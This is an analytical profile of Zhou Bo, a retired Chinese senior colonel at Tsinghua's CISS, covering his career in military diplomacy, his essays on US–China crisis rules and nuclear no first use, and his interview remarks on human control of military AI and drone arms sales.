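# Zhou Bo on military AI and managing US–China AI risk

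## Who Zhou Bo is and where his views are recorded

Zhou Bo (周波) is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Since 2020 he has been a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes and speaks in English, mostly for foreign audiences, about how China and the United States can avoid war with each other. He occasionally discusses artificial intelligence in that work, usually briefly. He spent most of his career talking to other countries' armed forces, and this has considerably influenced his outlook on AI.

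### A career in military diplomacy

Zhou joined the military in 1979 and served first in the air force command of the Guangzhou region, in southern China. In 1993 he moved to the foreign affairs side of the Ministry of National Defense, where he stayed for 27 years. In *Should the World Fear China?*, a collection of his essays, Zhou (2025) writes that his life "is not one of a scholar" and lists his ministry posts: desk officer and then desk chief for South Asia, deputy head of the bureau for West Asia and Africa, deputy head of the general planning bureau, defence attaché in Namibia, and director of the Centre for Security Cooperation. His CISS staff page, *ZHOU Bo*, also lists a master's degree (MPhil) in international relations from Cambridge, a visiting fellowship with the Australian Army in 1999, and courses at Harvard and the University of Westminster.

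Military diplomacy is a defence ministry's work with foreign armed forces. Attachés at embassies represent their military to the host country's. Desk officers prepare visits and negotiating positions, and delegations meet their counterparts or argue their country's case at security conferences. Much of this work goes into confidence-building measures, steps such as hotlines, notifications and conduct rules that lower the risk of war by accident or misreading.

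The work often fails. In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, an online magazine, Zhou recalled leading a delegation to the Pentagon "many years ago" to discuss encounters between the two militaries in the South China Sea. The two sides could not agree on how international maritime law applied to these encounters, and Zhou said he still does not know how to resolve the matter. He considers the South China Sea more dangerous than the Taiwan Strait because an accidental collision could happen there.

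Zhou's expertise is in talks and rules, and none of the posts he lists from 1993 on involved developing weapons, running nuclear forces or computing. He also does not claim inside knowledge of the PLA today. When The Wire China asked why its senior officers keep losing their jobs, he answered that he did not know what they had done and learned of such cases from published reports, like anyone else. He is therefore a useful source on how Chinese officers approach negotiation with Americans, but a weak one on what AI systems the PLA is building.

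### CISS and its China Forum

CISS is a university think tank with close ties to China's foreign policy establishment. Its founding director, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Da Wei, a professor, now runs it. Much of its work consists of Track II dialogues, in which scholars and former officials from two countries meet but do not negotiate for their governments. They can try out ideas without committing their governments to them, which serving diplomats cannot do. CISS (2026) reports that its series on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held its fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, with more than 40 people attending. A smaller series with European experts, which CISS runs with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, met there the day before (CISS, 2026). Zhou's fellowship at CISS is not evidence that he shares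 the positions his colleagues take in these dialogues.

Zhou also belongs to the centre's China Forum, a communication platform that CISS launched in 2019, dedicated to "telling China's story and helping the world understand China". The first half of that phrase echoes a slogan that Xi Jinping has urged on Chinese media and scholars since 2013. The Forum arranges and publicises interviews. It also republishes Zhou's English columns with Chinese translations, sometimes weeks after they first came out, so the original publication date is the one to use for dating his views. For example, one column appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, on 6 June 2026, in Chinese on the news site Guancha on 10 June, and on the CISS site on 2 July.

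### The forums, and in what capacity he attends

The best-known conference Zhou appears at is the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers, officers and scholars in Singapore. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, organises it with Singapore's defence ministry. CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to CNBC on Shangri-La Dialogue* calls it "Track 1.5", meaning that both serving officials and private experts take part. The dialogue began in 2002. According to Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, China has sent a delegation every year since 2007 except 2020 and 2021, when the organisers cancelled the event because of the pandemic.

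Between 2013 and 2019 Zhou belonged to China's military delegation and spoke in Singapore as one of its experts, a status that changed when he retired. In 2022 he gave CNBC an interview on the Chinese defence minister's speech, though the interview alone does not show that he was in Singapore. For 2024, CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Speaks at Shangri-La Dialogue* presents him as a fellow of the centre and describes interviews with the BBC, CNBC and others. The evidence of his attendance is firmer for 2025, when CISS's *DA Wei and ZHOU Bo Attend the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025) reports that he attended plenary sessions at the invitation of the IISS. He attended again in 2026. His June column, *赫格塞思对华立场急转,释放何种信号?* (Zhou, 2026), opens with him listening to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and thinking of the face-changing act in Sichuan opera.

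China's official military delegations in those last two years came from other institutions. Li (2025), in *PLA National Defense University delegation to attend Shangri-La Dialogue*, reports that the 2025 delegation came from the university. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese military delegation attends Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore*, lists members from the same university, the PLA Academy of Military Science and the navy. So the centre's biography, which still describes Zhou as speaking "as a PLA delegate" in Singapore, reflects his position before 2020.

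Zhou told Global Times in 2025 that more than 20 international outlets had asked to interview him before he landed. This may be partly because China's official delegations are thin. Its defence ministers used to come, and The Tribune (2026), an Indian newspaper, called the 2026 group "a bantamweight delegation". Zhou, a retired senior colonel who speaks fluent English and answers questions, fills some of that gap.

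The Munich Security Conference, held in Germany every February, draws more heads of government. Fu Ying, writing for China-US Focus, counted 32 heads of state and government and 77 cabinet ministers at the 2020 meeting. According to his biography, Zhou has also spoken there as a PLA delegate, though it doesn't give the years. He attended the 2025 conference as a scholar. *解决俄乌冲突,中国可发挥三重作用* (Zhou, 2025) is the text of an interview he gave there to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, whose reporter introduced him as a former military man, now at Tsinghua, and a regular at the event.

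China has its own security forum, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. Zheng (2025), in *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum promotes solutions to global security governance challenges*, reports that more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations took part in its twelfth meeting, in September 2025. Zhou's book mentions the forum, but his CISS biographies name only those in Singapore and Munich, so saying he attended in any given year would be a guess.

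He also speaks in smaller settings. Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that Zhou told Europeans at a workshop at Chatham House, the London institute, that Beijing had no interest in acting as a "world's policeman".

### The essays and the 2025 book

Zhou began writing for newspapers as a hobby in 2013, while still serving in the military. CISS's *Zhou Bo* (2023) credited him with more than 100 essays and opinion pieces in English, and the centre later counted more than 180. He thinks his pieces became popular partly because he wrote in English for foreign publications, where Chinese voices were rare.

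*Should the World Fear China?* collects 102 of these pieces, written between 2013 and 2024. Half come from the South China Morning Post and the rest from outlets such as Foreign Affairs, the Financial Times, The New York Times and China Daily. The title is a question the German newspaper Die Zeit asked him in 2023. The book's five parts cover, in order, China's relations with the United States, coexistence with its neighbors, the protection of Chinese interests, China's duties to the rest of the world, and where the international order is heading.

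No part title mentions AI, and the index of the Hong Kong edition lists the subject in five places: pages 26–27, 33, 87–88, 195–196 and 248. The essays average a little over four pages and no AI entry runs longer than two, so almost certainly none of the essays is devoted to AI. Some of the same pages are also indexed under cyberspace (26 and 33), outer space (26 and 27), and CISS and Brookings, the hosts of the AI dialogue (248). The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and procedures for warships that meet by chance, is indexed on 14 pages, compared with eight for AI. Over those eleven years, Zhou treated AI as a side topic within great-power relations and gave more attention to ships and aircraft.

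Zhou has discussed AI more recently in an April 2024 interview, summarised in CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*; in a segment on the AI future in a January 2026 podcast, Stimson Center's *What China Wants* (2026); and in a paragraph of the column on Hegseth. His publisher's author page, Hurst's *Zhou Bo*, lists a second book, *Ten Myths About China*.

### Terms for AI and war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone qualifies if an operator launches it over an area and its software then picks out a truck and dives at it, but not if the operator steers it onto the truck.

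Human control is the principle that people, not AI, decide on the use of force. Governments and scholars dispute its scope. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike, while on a looser one, people need only set the limits beforehand and be able to stop the system.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. AI could enter that chain at several points, such as sifting radar and satellite data for signs of a launch. A promise to keep the final decision with a human therefore doesn't settle how much software shapes what that human sees. A related term, no first use, is a state's pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, and it matters a great deal to Zhou.

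### Does he speak for Beijing?

Zhou Bo does not formally speak for the Chinese government or military. He holds no office in either, and he writes in *Should the World Fear China?* (2025) that its views are "completely mine", though he also thanks the defence ministry office where he worked for nearly three decades. Others still link him to the military. Hurst, the book's publisher, describes him as "a regular PLA speaker", and The National Interest's *If There Is a War over Taiwan, Its Because America Started It* calls him "connected to the People's Liberation Army", based on an honorary fellowship at its Academy of Military Science. He does have some current ties, as CISS lists him as a supervisor of foreign officers at the PLA National Defense University. CISS's account of the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue also says that he and Da Wei gave interviews to "articulate China's positions and refute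 misinformation", which is closer to a spokesman's task than a scholar's.

In endorsements for Zhou's book, George Yeo, a former foreign minister of Singapore, praises "a Chinese perspective shorn of propaganda", while Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, calls Zhou one of the leading voices of "soft Chinese diplomacy". Both endorsements are promotional, but Cox's description seems more accurate.

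The Wire China interview has examples of both independence and loyalty. On nuclear weapons, Zhou went further than his government does in public. He argued that China's conventional strength around Taiwan is growing and that some Americans had responded by calling for nuclear strikes in the strait, naming the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby as one of them. "So I would suggest that China increase its nuclear weapons arsenal," he said, not to parity with the United States, but far enough that Washington permanently gives up the idea that it could win a nuclear war. Beijing's declared policy is to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, and its officials do not campaign for a bigger stockpile. By American estimates the stockpile was already growing, so Zhou departed from the official wording more than from the practice. He then endorsed no first use, which is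 official policy.

On Taiwan he gave the standard position that reunification "is a must", peaceful means are preferable, and Beijing has not lost patience. He listed the three conditions under which China's anti-secession law permits force: a declaration of independence, foreign efforts leading to separation, and the exhaustion of all hope of a peaceful outcome. He thinks only the last really matters. He also denied that China is expansionist, arguing that its disputes with India, in the South China Sea and over Taiwan are all about sovereignty, but this assumes the claims that its neighbours contest. He told the magazine that China "hasn't killed a single foreigner overseas" in more than 40 years. His own book records the deaths of twenty Indian soldiers in a brawl with Chinese troops in 2020, so the statement is true only if a disputed land border doesn't count as overseas.

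Zhou often shows both habits in one answer, saying what officials will not while still supporting their policy. When asked why China had not been firmer with Moscow over Ukraine, he spoke of "Russia's invasion", a phrase that Chinese diplomats avoid. He then defended their avoiding it by saying that Beijing's call for respect for sovereignty was "the Chinese way of criticizing Russia". His proposals on AI may likewise match what Beijing wants, but only a Chinese government text can establish that.

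## His essays on crisis rules, nuclear restraint and AI

Zhou's writing on AI grew out of his earlier interest in the rules that keep Chinese and American ships and aircraft from colliding. He connected the two subjects in an essay for the South China Morning Post in early 2021 and returned to AI in a policy brief in July 2025. In between, he wrote several essays urging the nuclear powers to adopt no first use. Those essays don't discuss AI, but their reasoning affects what kind of AI agreement he could support without contradicting himself.

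### The 2021 essay

Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, begins with the first meeting of the Crisis Communications Working Group, which Chinese and US defence officials held in October 2020. Earlier talks had been about "accidents", but this one was about a "crisis", including what the two militaries should do after an incident. Zhou took the new word as a sign that both sides had begun to worry about losing control.

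He then explains why two decades of earlier talks had gone badly. American ships and aircraft regularly operate in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and Washington considers this its right. The Americans wanted technical rules for close encounters, while the Chinese wanted the encounters to stop. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away." In *Trust but Talk*, a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Zhou (2025) adds that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The Americans came to discuss safety, while the Chinese came to discuss security.

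Zhou's solution is "professionalism", by which he means that crews follow agreed procedures and militaries keep talking, however hostile their governments are. He credits this with helping to keep the Cold War from becoming open war, and cites the strategic arms talks and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These are odd examples because they limited weapons and had little to do with how crews behave.

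The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he had praised seven years earlier, fits his argument better. Zhou (2014) recalls in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* that in the late 1960s American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped each other and aircraft made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two sides signed the agreement at the Moscow summit four years later. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said such incidents were "way down".

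Zhou thinks the US–China case may be harder than the US–Soviet one, for two reasons. Moscow and Washington had clear spheres of influence that kept their forces apart, whereas American warships regularly sail past islands that China claims. The Soviet Union and the United States could also destroy each other, and he sees no such balance between Beijing and Washington. The second point is debatable, since even a few surviving Chinese warheads would make a nuclear war disastrous for the United States.

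Zhou advises the two militaries to observe their existing agreements and resume the joint drills they held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. He adds that, as the gap between them narrows, they also need to discuss "strategic equilibrium" in cyber, AI and space.

Zhou wrote three sentences on AI. He argued that if the weaponization of AI cannot be prevented, China and the United States "could lead in building international norms" and in "reducing risks related to AI-enabled military systems", and that they should do this soon, while AI is still young. In the third sentence, he borrowed a point from John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, that militaries will be reluctant to give up AI capabilities once they have paid to build them in.

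He named no particular norm and did not mention human control or autonomous weapons. His cyber proposals are much more specific. He wanted both sides to refrain from attacking military command systems and eventually to exchange lists of forbidden targets. He had a precedent for cyber, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 2013 and agreed to warn each other of cyber exercises. He cited no equivalent for AI, which may be why the AI passage is so general.

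The passage also resembles a discussion then under way at his own centre. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) had just described three day-long Track II dialogues on AI-enabled military systems, which CISS and Brookings organised with two foundations. The journalist Sarah Zheng quoted Fu Ying on the view among experts that "the weaponisation of artificial intelligence is inevitable". Zhou presented this as a condition ("if") and cited Allen by name, so he probably drew on that dialogue, though he may not have taken part in it.

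Zhou doesn't define "strategic equilibrium", but he had used the phrase before. In *China and US may be rivals, but cooperation is possible and desirable*, Zhou (2020) rejects an American proposal for nuclear disarmament talks with China and Russia. He wrote that the proposal was like "a fat man inviting a lean man to go on a diet together", because the US had over 6,000 warheads and China had far fewer. He saw a smaller gap in cyberwarfare, space and AI. He therefore seems to use "equilibrium" to mean a rough balance that makes limits fair to both sides. On this view, AI is a better subject for talks than warheads, but a country that fell behind in military AI would have a reason to delay them.

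In that earlier essay he also said that before any talks on the new fields, Washington had to lift the legal limits it had placed on exchanges with the PLA since 2000. He left this condition out of the 2021 essay.

### The rules for ships and aircraft

The professionalism Zhou has in mind is set out in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. New Zealand proposed the code in 1994, and the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, endorsed it in Qingdao in April 2014. Zhou reported a unanimous vote, while the U.S. Pacific Fleet reported "an overwhelming majority".

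Under the Code, ships keep a safe speed and distance and stay clear of other navies' formations. They do not point guns, missiles or fire-control radars (which guide weapons onto a target) at the ships and aircraft they meet. Pilots avoid aerobatics and mock attacks near ships.

That August a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident pushed Washington to get results before a summit in November, when the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters. The preamble of the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to the Code and to the 1972 international collision regulations. In September 2015, a Department of Defense supplement added rules for encounters between aircraft.

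Neither the Code nor the air rules are legally binding. CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* points out that the air rules create no new obligations. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) highlights that pilots are to follow them only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive off a spy plane could easily claim an exception. The collision regulations are binding, because both countries are parties to the treaty behind them and it covers their naval ships.

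Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, liked the memorandum because it was tactical. Most existing channels served senior officials, whereas these rules were for the sailors and airmen who meet every day, and they applied anywhere in the world. But he wrote that there was "no easy answer" to whether China has accepted American spying if a Chinese captain keeps a safe distance from an American ship gathering intelligence off China's coast.

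Another weakness of the Code is that it applies only to naval ships and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement vessels such as coast guard ships, according to the academic article *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*.

Zhou cares about these rules because he thinks the two militaries are most likely to clash by accident. He therefore considers the South China Sea more dangerous than the Taiwan Strait. He told The Wire China in 2025 that governments examine every word and move over Taiwan, so a war there would not start by accident. In his 2025 brief, he cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in two years, about one every four days, and concludes that another deadly collision is in theory "a question of when, not if".

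"More dangerous" here means more likely to produce an incident. In his book's introduction, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Zhou Bo on Should the World Fear China?*, Zhou says only Taiwan could drag China and the United States into full-scale conflict. The 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane killed the Chinese pilot, yet diplomats settled it in 11 days.

In early 2023 Zhou called for a US–China version of the 1972 agreement and suggested joint air force drills. The South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* reports a response from Drew Thompson, who had managed military relations with China at the Pentagon. Thompson said that Washington and Moscow began negotiating only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. He doubted that the PLA would join air drills, since it might see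 them as accepting American surveillance flights. He also said that no memorandum would prevent an incident if pilots fly unprofessionally. This is a serious problem for Zhou's approach, because the rules are supposed to encourage professionalism but also depend on it.

The two militaries still discuss such encounters. Heraldez (2025) reports that American and PLA officers met in Honolulu in November 2025 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for regular talks on safety at sea.

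### An illustration: a drone closes on a warship

In 2014 Zhou mentioned American drones among the craft that come to China's exclusive economic zone, but he did not ask how the Code would apply to them. In a hypothetical case, which is not Zhou's, an American destroyer is sailing at night in the South China Sea when an uncrewed Chinese boat turns towards it and closes to 300 metres.

Some rules carry over easily because they cover how a craft moves rather than who is aboard. The boat should keep a safe speed and distance, and should not make a mock attack run or point a fire-control radar at the destroyer. Engineers can write these limits into the boat's software, and the destroyer's crew can record a breach.

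The boat's legal status is less clear. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Schmitt and Goddard (2017) say it is unsettled whether uncrewed craft are ships in law, and they think such craft are unlikely to be warships. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. China could therefore argue that the boat falls outside a code for naval ships.

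The rules start to fail when vessels need to communicate. According to China's presentation of the Code to the ASEAN Regional Forum (2019), ships that can't see each other well use flags, lights and sound to show their intentions. If a person on shore is steering the boat, the destroyer's captain can hail that person by radio, provided the boat relays the call and nobody is jamming the link. If software is choosing the manoeuvre, the boat can still signal a turn, but the captain has nobody to question or persuade.

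In the 2021 essay, Zhou wrote that a safe distance depends partly on understanding the other vessel's "maneuvering intentions". Captains learn to read these by meeting other captains, but they have no such experience with software, which may also behave differently after an update. Joint drills would not help much unless the two navies tested their software together, and neither is likely to show the other how its software controls its boats. The 2015 air rules also say that aircrew should avoid rude language and gestures, which is irrelevant to an aircraft with no crew aboard.

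Removing the crew could make an incident less serious, because sinking an uncrewed boat kills nobody. But for the same reason, a navy may send an uncrewed boat closer to a destroyer than it would send sailors. The destroyer's captain has a crew to protect and knows that such boats can carry explosives. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), a think tank at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that such low-level confrontations "might unexpectedly ignite" if one side misjudges how the other will respond. It also doubts that maritime law alone will restrain uncrewed vessels.

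Zhou's approach could still work with autonomous craft, but it would have to depend on the professionalism of the people who test the software, set its limits and answer for it. At a minimum, the two navies would need a signal that shows when a craft is steering itself and a way to contact the officer responsible for that craft.

### No first use

Zhou has argued for no first use since at least June 2016, when he wrote about it for China-US Focus. He made his fullest case in *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*, published in Foreign Policy in August 2024 (Zhou, 2024). He argues that governments should give up for now on limiting the number of nuclear weapons and instead limit "the policies that govern their use", because nuclear states will neither ban their weapons nor cut their stockpiles. None of them has signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia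 suspended its last arms control treaty with the United States in 2023, and by one estimate China's stockpile grew from 410 to 500 warheads in a year.

He argues that every nuclear power can safely make a no-first-use pledge, because a state that does so keeps all the weapons it needs to retaliate. China made the pledge in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. He also thinks the American position is already close to no first use, since Washington says it would use nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances".

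Zhou cites a precedent from 1998. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices that May, China and the United States jointly declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could check where the other's missiles were aimed, and either could quickly retarget its own. Zhou concedes that the declaration was "largely a symbolic and unverifiable step", but he values it because it eased tensions and led to a similar statement by all five permanent members of the UN Security Council in 2000.

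He wants no first use to spread in the same way. China and Russia have had such an agreement since 2001. China and the United States could follow, which he thinks would also reduce the danger from accidental collisions at sea and in the air. An agreement in Europe would come later and be harder to reach. He suggests that NATO make a unilateral no-first-use pledge towards Russia, then promise to stop expanding if Russia makes a pledge too. In *Ukraine war*, Zhou (2023) has Britain and France joining after the United States, and Russia joining last.

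Zhou acknowledges that American scholars have long debated whether Beijing would keep its pledge if an attack on Taiwan were failing. He answers that China is now strong enough to win without nuclear weapons, and that Chinese delegates said so at semi-official talks in Shanghai in March 2024. His answer does not address what China would do if it were wrong about its strength and began to lose.

His own explanation of Russia's policy adds to the doubt. Zhou (2022), in *World needs 'no first use' pledge by US, Nato and Russia*, writes that Moscow pledged no first use in 1982, when it was confident in its conventional forces, and dropped the pledge in 1993, after those forces had decayed. By his account, states keep the pledge while they expect to win without nuclear weapons.

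His appeal to Washington has the same problem. In 2022 he wrote that the United States was better able than any other country to make the pledge because of its "overwhelming conventional military superiority". He also wrote that the gap was closing in the western Pacific, and in 2025 he told The Wire China that some Americans had turned to nuclear options because they had lost their advantage there. By his own reasoning, the pledge becomes harder for Washington to make as China's conventional forces improve.

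Zhou also defends promises that can't be verified. "Even symbolism is useful", he wrote in 2022, if it makes nuclear powers morally responsible for the security of others. This is reasonable, since making a pledge public makes it more politically damaging to break. But a declaration isn't enough by itself. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues in a paper on new military technologies that norms grow out of a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour, which declarations can reinforce but not create.

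### From no first use to AI

Zhou does not mention AI in the 2024 essay, but its logic would support some kinds of AI pledge. Even if nobody can count or cap military AI systems, governments can promise not to use them in certain ways. The promise could be worth making without inspections, and China and the United States could make it first and invite others to join.

A limit on AI differs from a no-first-use pledge in two ways that weaken the comparison. Everyone would see a nuclear explosion that broke the pledge, but a state that let software make a launch decision might never be found out. No first use also leaves a state able to retaliate, whereas a limit on AI might not. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could believe that it needs automation to strike back.

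Zhou says in the 2025 brief that cooperation matters most in AI, cyber and outer space. One of his sixteen recommendations is to ensure "absolute human oversight" over any use of AI in nuclear command and control. He calls this presumably the most important principle for the two governments to agree on. The recommendation is far more specific than anything he wrote about AI in 2021.

He then says that talks on it are a long way off, because each side would first have to describe its nuclear command and control system to the other, which "won't happen in the foreseeable future". He returns to his equilibrium argument, saying that China might become more willing to discuss nuclear matters if its arsenal grows and the gap with the United States narrows. In the meantime, he considers no first use the more realistic priority, though he admits that Washington will find it hard to accept because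 America's allies want its nuclear protection.

Here Zhou asks more of an AI pledge than of a nuclear one. He praised the 1998 statement even though it did not require either country to describe its missile forces. The brief also does not mention that Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, eight months earlier. His objection is stronger against a detailed agreement. "Absolute" oversight of "any application" would cover the software that sorts warning data as well as the launch order, and neither side could judge the other's compliance without knowing where that software is used.

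Putting no first use ahead of human oversight also leaves the risk that a state strikes first by mistake. A state that promises only to retaliate has to know whether it has been attacked. If AI in its warning system mistook a satellite launch or a sensor fault for incoming missiles, its leaders might fire before anything had landed. The pledge would not stop them, because they would believe they were retaliating.

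## His interviews and forum remarks on AI in war

Zhou called for "absolute human oversight" of AI in nuclear command in his 2025 brief, and he had said almost the same thing to a newspaper fifteen months earlier. He usually discusses AI this way, in a few sentences, after an interviewer raises it late in a long conversation about Taiwan or Ukraine. Sometimes a report mentions AI but doesn't quote him on it. CISS's *Zhou Bo in BBC interview* describes a 2021 BBC report that counted AI among the Chinese advances worrying Western observers, but Zhou's quoted replies are about strengthening the navy and about China having "no intention of policing the world".

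### The April 2024 interview

His fullest spoken remarks on AI are in *China used water cannon as 'deterrence' against Philippine coastguard*, a South China Morning Post interview of 29 April 2024. He discusses AI in three answers near the middle. The quotations here follow a blog's repost of the text.

When the newspaper asked what lessons Beijing would draw from the war in Ukraine, Zhou said Russia had started the war with no drones, encrypted communications or precision-guided bombs, and had since improved. He overstated Russia's early weakness, since it opened the invasion with cruise missiles, but his point was that armies have to adapt. He said Ukraine and the Red Sea had shown that drones, which once seemed supplementary, were now "a new combat platform", so the PLA had to keep pace with new technologies, "including drones and maybe artificial intelligence one day". He warned against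 relying on them completely, because soldiers in Ukraine were still using artillery and digging trenches.

"Maybe" and "one day" make this a weak forecast. CISS's summary, that AI "could play a key role in future military conflicts", makes Zhou sound more convinced than he was.

Zhou was then asked how China was applying AI in its military and whether it could cooperate with the United States. He gave few details on the first part. He said China had advanced drones of all sorts, but he didn't think anyone had yet applied AI "directly" in warfare, and he thought even the United States had not demonstrated it.

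Whether this was true in April 2024 depends on what "directly" means. In May 2024, Asia Financial noted that critics partly blamed Israel's alleged use of AI for the huge death toll in Gaza. Press accounts described software that proposed targets to officers, so Zhou could have answered that people still ordered the strikes. Either way, the remark is now out of date. Yuan (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security experts, describes AI as already "deeply integrated into military systems" and gives the example of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which devastated the country's top leadership within hours.

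Zhou recalled that Xi and Biden had agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to hold government talks on AI, but had not specified whether the militaries would take part. He assumed that military talks were "not entirely impossible in the long term", because both countries understand the importance of human control of weapons systems. He added that advanced AI had made the issue more acute. These remarks are the closest he came in the interview to a position on autonomous weapons, and he did not say how much control people must keep.

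The interviewer then asked whether the two countries could start with the most dangerous applications, such as nuclear weapons. Zhou thought this would be difficult in the near future because the subject was so sensitive. He said that the countries held no official nuclear consultations, that they would hold none unless China drastically enlarged its arsenal or the United States massively cut its own, and that "neither is possible."

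Both parts of that answer have problems. According to Asia Financial, the two governments had met to discuss nuclear weapons in November 2023, and Beijing had then declined a follow-on meeting. So official talks had begun without any change in the arsenals. Zhou also changed his mind about the Chinese arsenal, or at least about how freely he could discuss it. A year later he told The Wire China that it should grow.

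Although the talks were still distant, he then said that both countries should keep advanced AI away from "the most crucial military areas", including nuclear weapons, and that "absolute human control" of nuclear command and control mattered most. He did not distinguish between these two limits. Keeping AI out of nuclear forces would rule out software that sorts warning data, whereas human control would permit it as long as people made the decisions. The July 2025 brief calls for human oversight of "any application" of AI in nuclear command, which implies that there will be some, so he seems to have moved towards the more permissive limit.

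### Dual-use goods and chips

In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, Andrew Peaple asked Zhou whether it was difficult to claim that China wasn't supporting Russia's war. Zhou replied that the two countries were carrying on normal trade, which had grown because Russia had lost access to European suppliers. Some of the goods were "dual use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In such cases, he said, "you have to assume it is for civilian use first". He compared them to oil and gas, which he said people don't normally consider military products, even though an army can use them in its trucks.

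The argument isn't strong even for trade with Russia. A country at war diverts more of its imports to the army, so the presumption that goods are for civilian use is less reliable in wartime, when other governments most want to know where the goods are going.

Zhou was defending Chinese exports to Russia when he presumed that dual-use goods are civilian until shown otherwise, and he did not mention advanced computer chips. Applied to chips, that rule would undermine Washington's restrictions on selling them to China, which exist partly because the PLA could use them for military AI. Zhou may well object to those restrictions, as most Chinese commentators do, but this interview is not evidence that he does.

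He came a little closer to the subject of export controls when he discussed tariffs on the Stimson Center's podcast. He said that China had its own "lethal weapons" in the trade war, and that it had discovered the power of its rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, only after being "pushed to the corner". He later said that European carmakers were setting up research centres in China partly because of its progress in AI. The remarks suggest that he sees technology as a source of both bargaining power and mutual business. He did not say which technologies, if any, a government may fairly withhold from a rival.

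### The forecast about drones and arms sales

By late 2025, Zhou was treating AI as part of current weapons. In September, *China's AI military upgrade explained* (2025), a clip of under two minutes from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, featured him discussing the uncrewed and AI-based weapons in Beijing's V-Day parade. Three months later, he forecast where such weapons would come from.

Zhou was a guest on a Stimson Center podcast released on 14 January 2026. The host, Peter Slezkine, said they were recording almost exactly 11 months into Donald Trump's second term, which dates the conversation to about 20 December 2025. After they had discussed tariffs, Japan, Taiwan and Ukraine, Slezkine ended by asking whether AI would be the foundation of state power or the death knell of human civilisation.

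Zhou chose neither, saying that AI was already changing everybody's life and that "we are not fully sure how it might evolve itself". As an example of this unpredictability, he predicted that the United States and China would together come to dominate international arms sales.

He ranked China as the fourth-largest arms exporter, behind the United States, France and Russia. He expected many countries to keep buying American weapons because they are reliable and tested in combat, though expensive, and American allies to buy them for political reasons as well. He said Chinese weapons are reliable too and that some have now been tested in combat, citing drones in the Middle East and fighter aircraft in the fighting between India and Pakistan. He argued that China and the United States are both dominant in applying AI, whereas "you haven't heard much from Japan or Europe". Because armies will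 increasingly fight with drones, he predicted, buyers will turn to these two countries.

His example was Indonesia, which was buying both the French Rafale and the Chinese J-10. He guessed that the Rafales would take five years to arrive and their pilots another five to train, and that by then perhaps a third of military aircraft would be drones. He also mentioned an official video of China's J-20 fighter flying in formation with an electronic warfare aircraft and a drone.

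His ranking was right when he gave it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share of major arms exports in 2020–24 at 43 per cent, France's at just under 10, Russia's at about 8 and China's at about 6. Almost two-thirds of China's exports went to Pakistan. To share the market with the United States, China would have to pass two competitors and win many more customers. Passing Russia looks feasible, because Russia needs its weapons for its own war and its exports have collapsed. Passing France would be harder, and the Indonesian example doesn't help, because Indonesia bought the French aircraft too and its pilots will have to learn to fly both it and the J-10.

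The argument is weakest in its step from AI to drones. A country does not need the best AI models to make a useful drone. A cheap chip can run the software that keeps a small drone on its target after jamming has cut the radio link, and countries with no leading AI company have done very well in this market. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries. Russia bought Iran's Shahed attack drones and then set up a factory to build its own version. Ukraine makes millions of drones and has more recent experience of what works in combat than either China or the United States. The Stockholm figures leave out the smallest drones, so they understate the number of suppliers.

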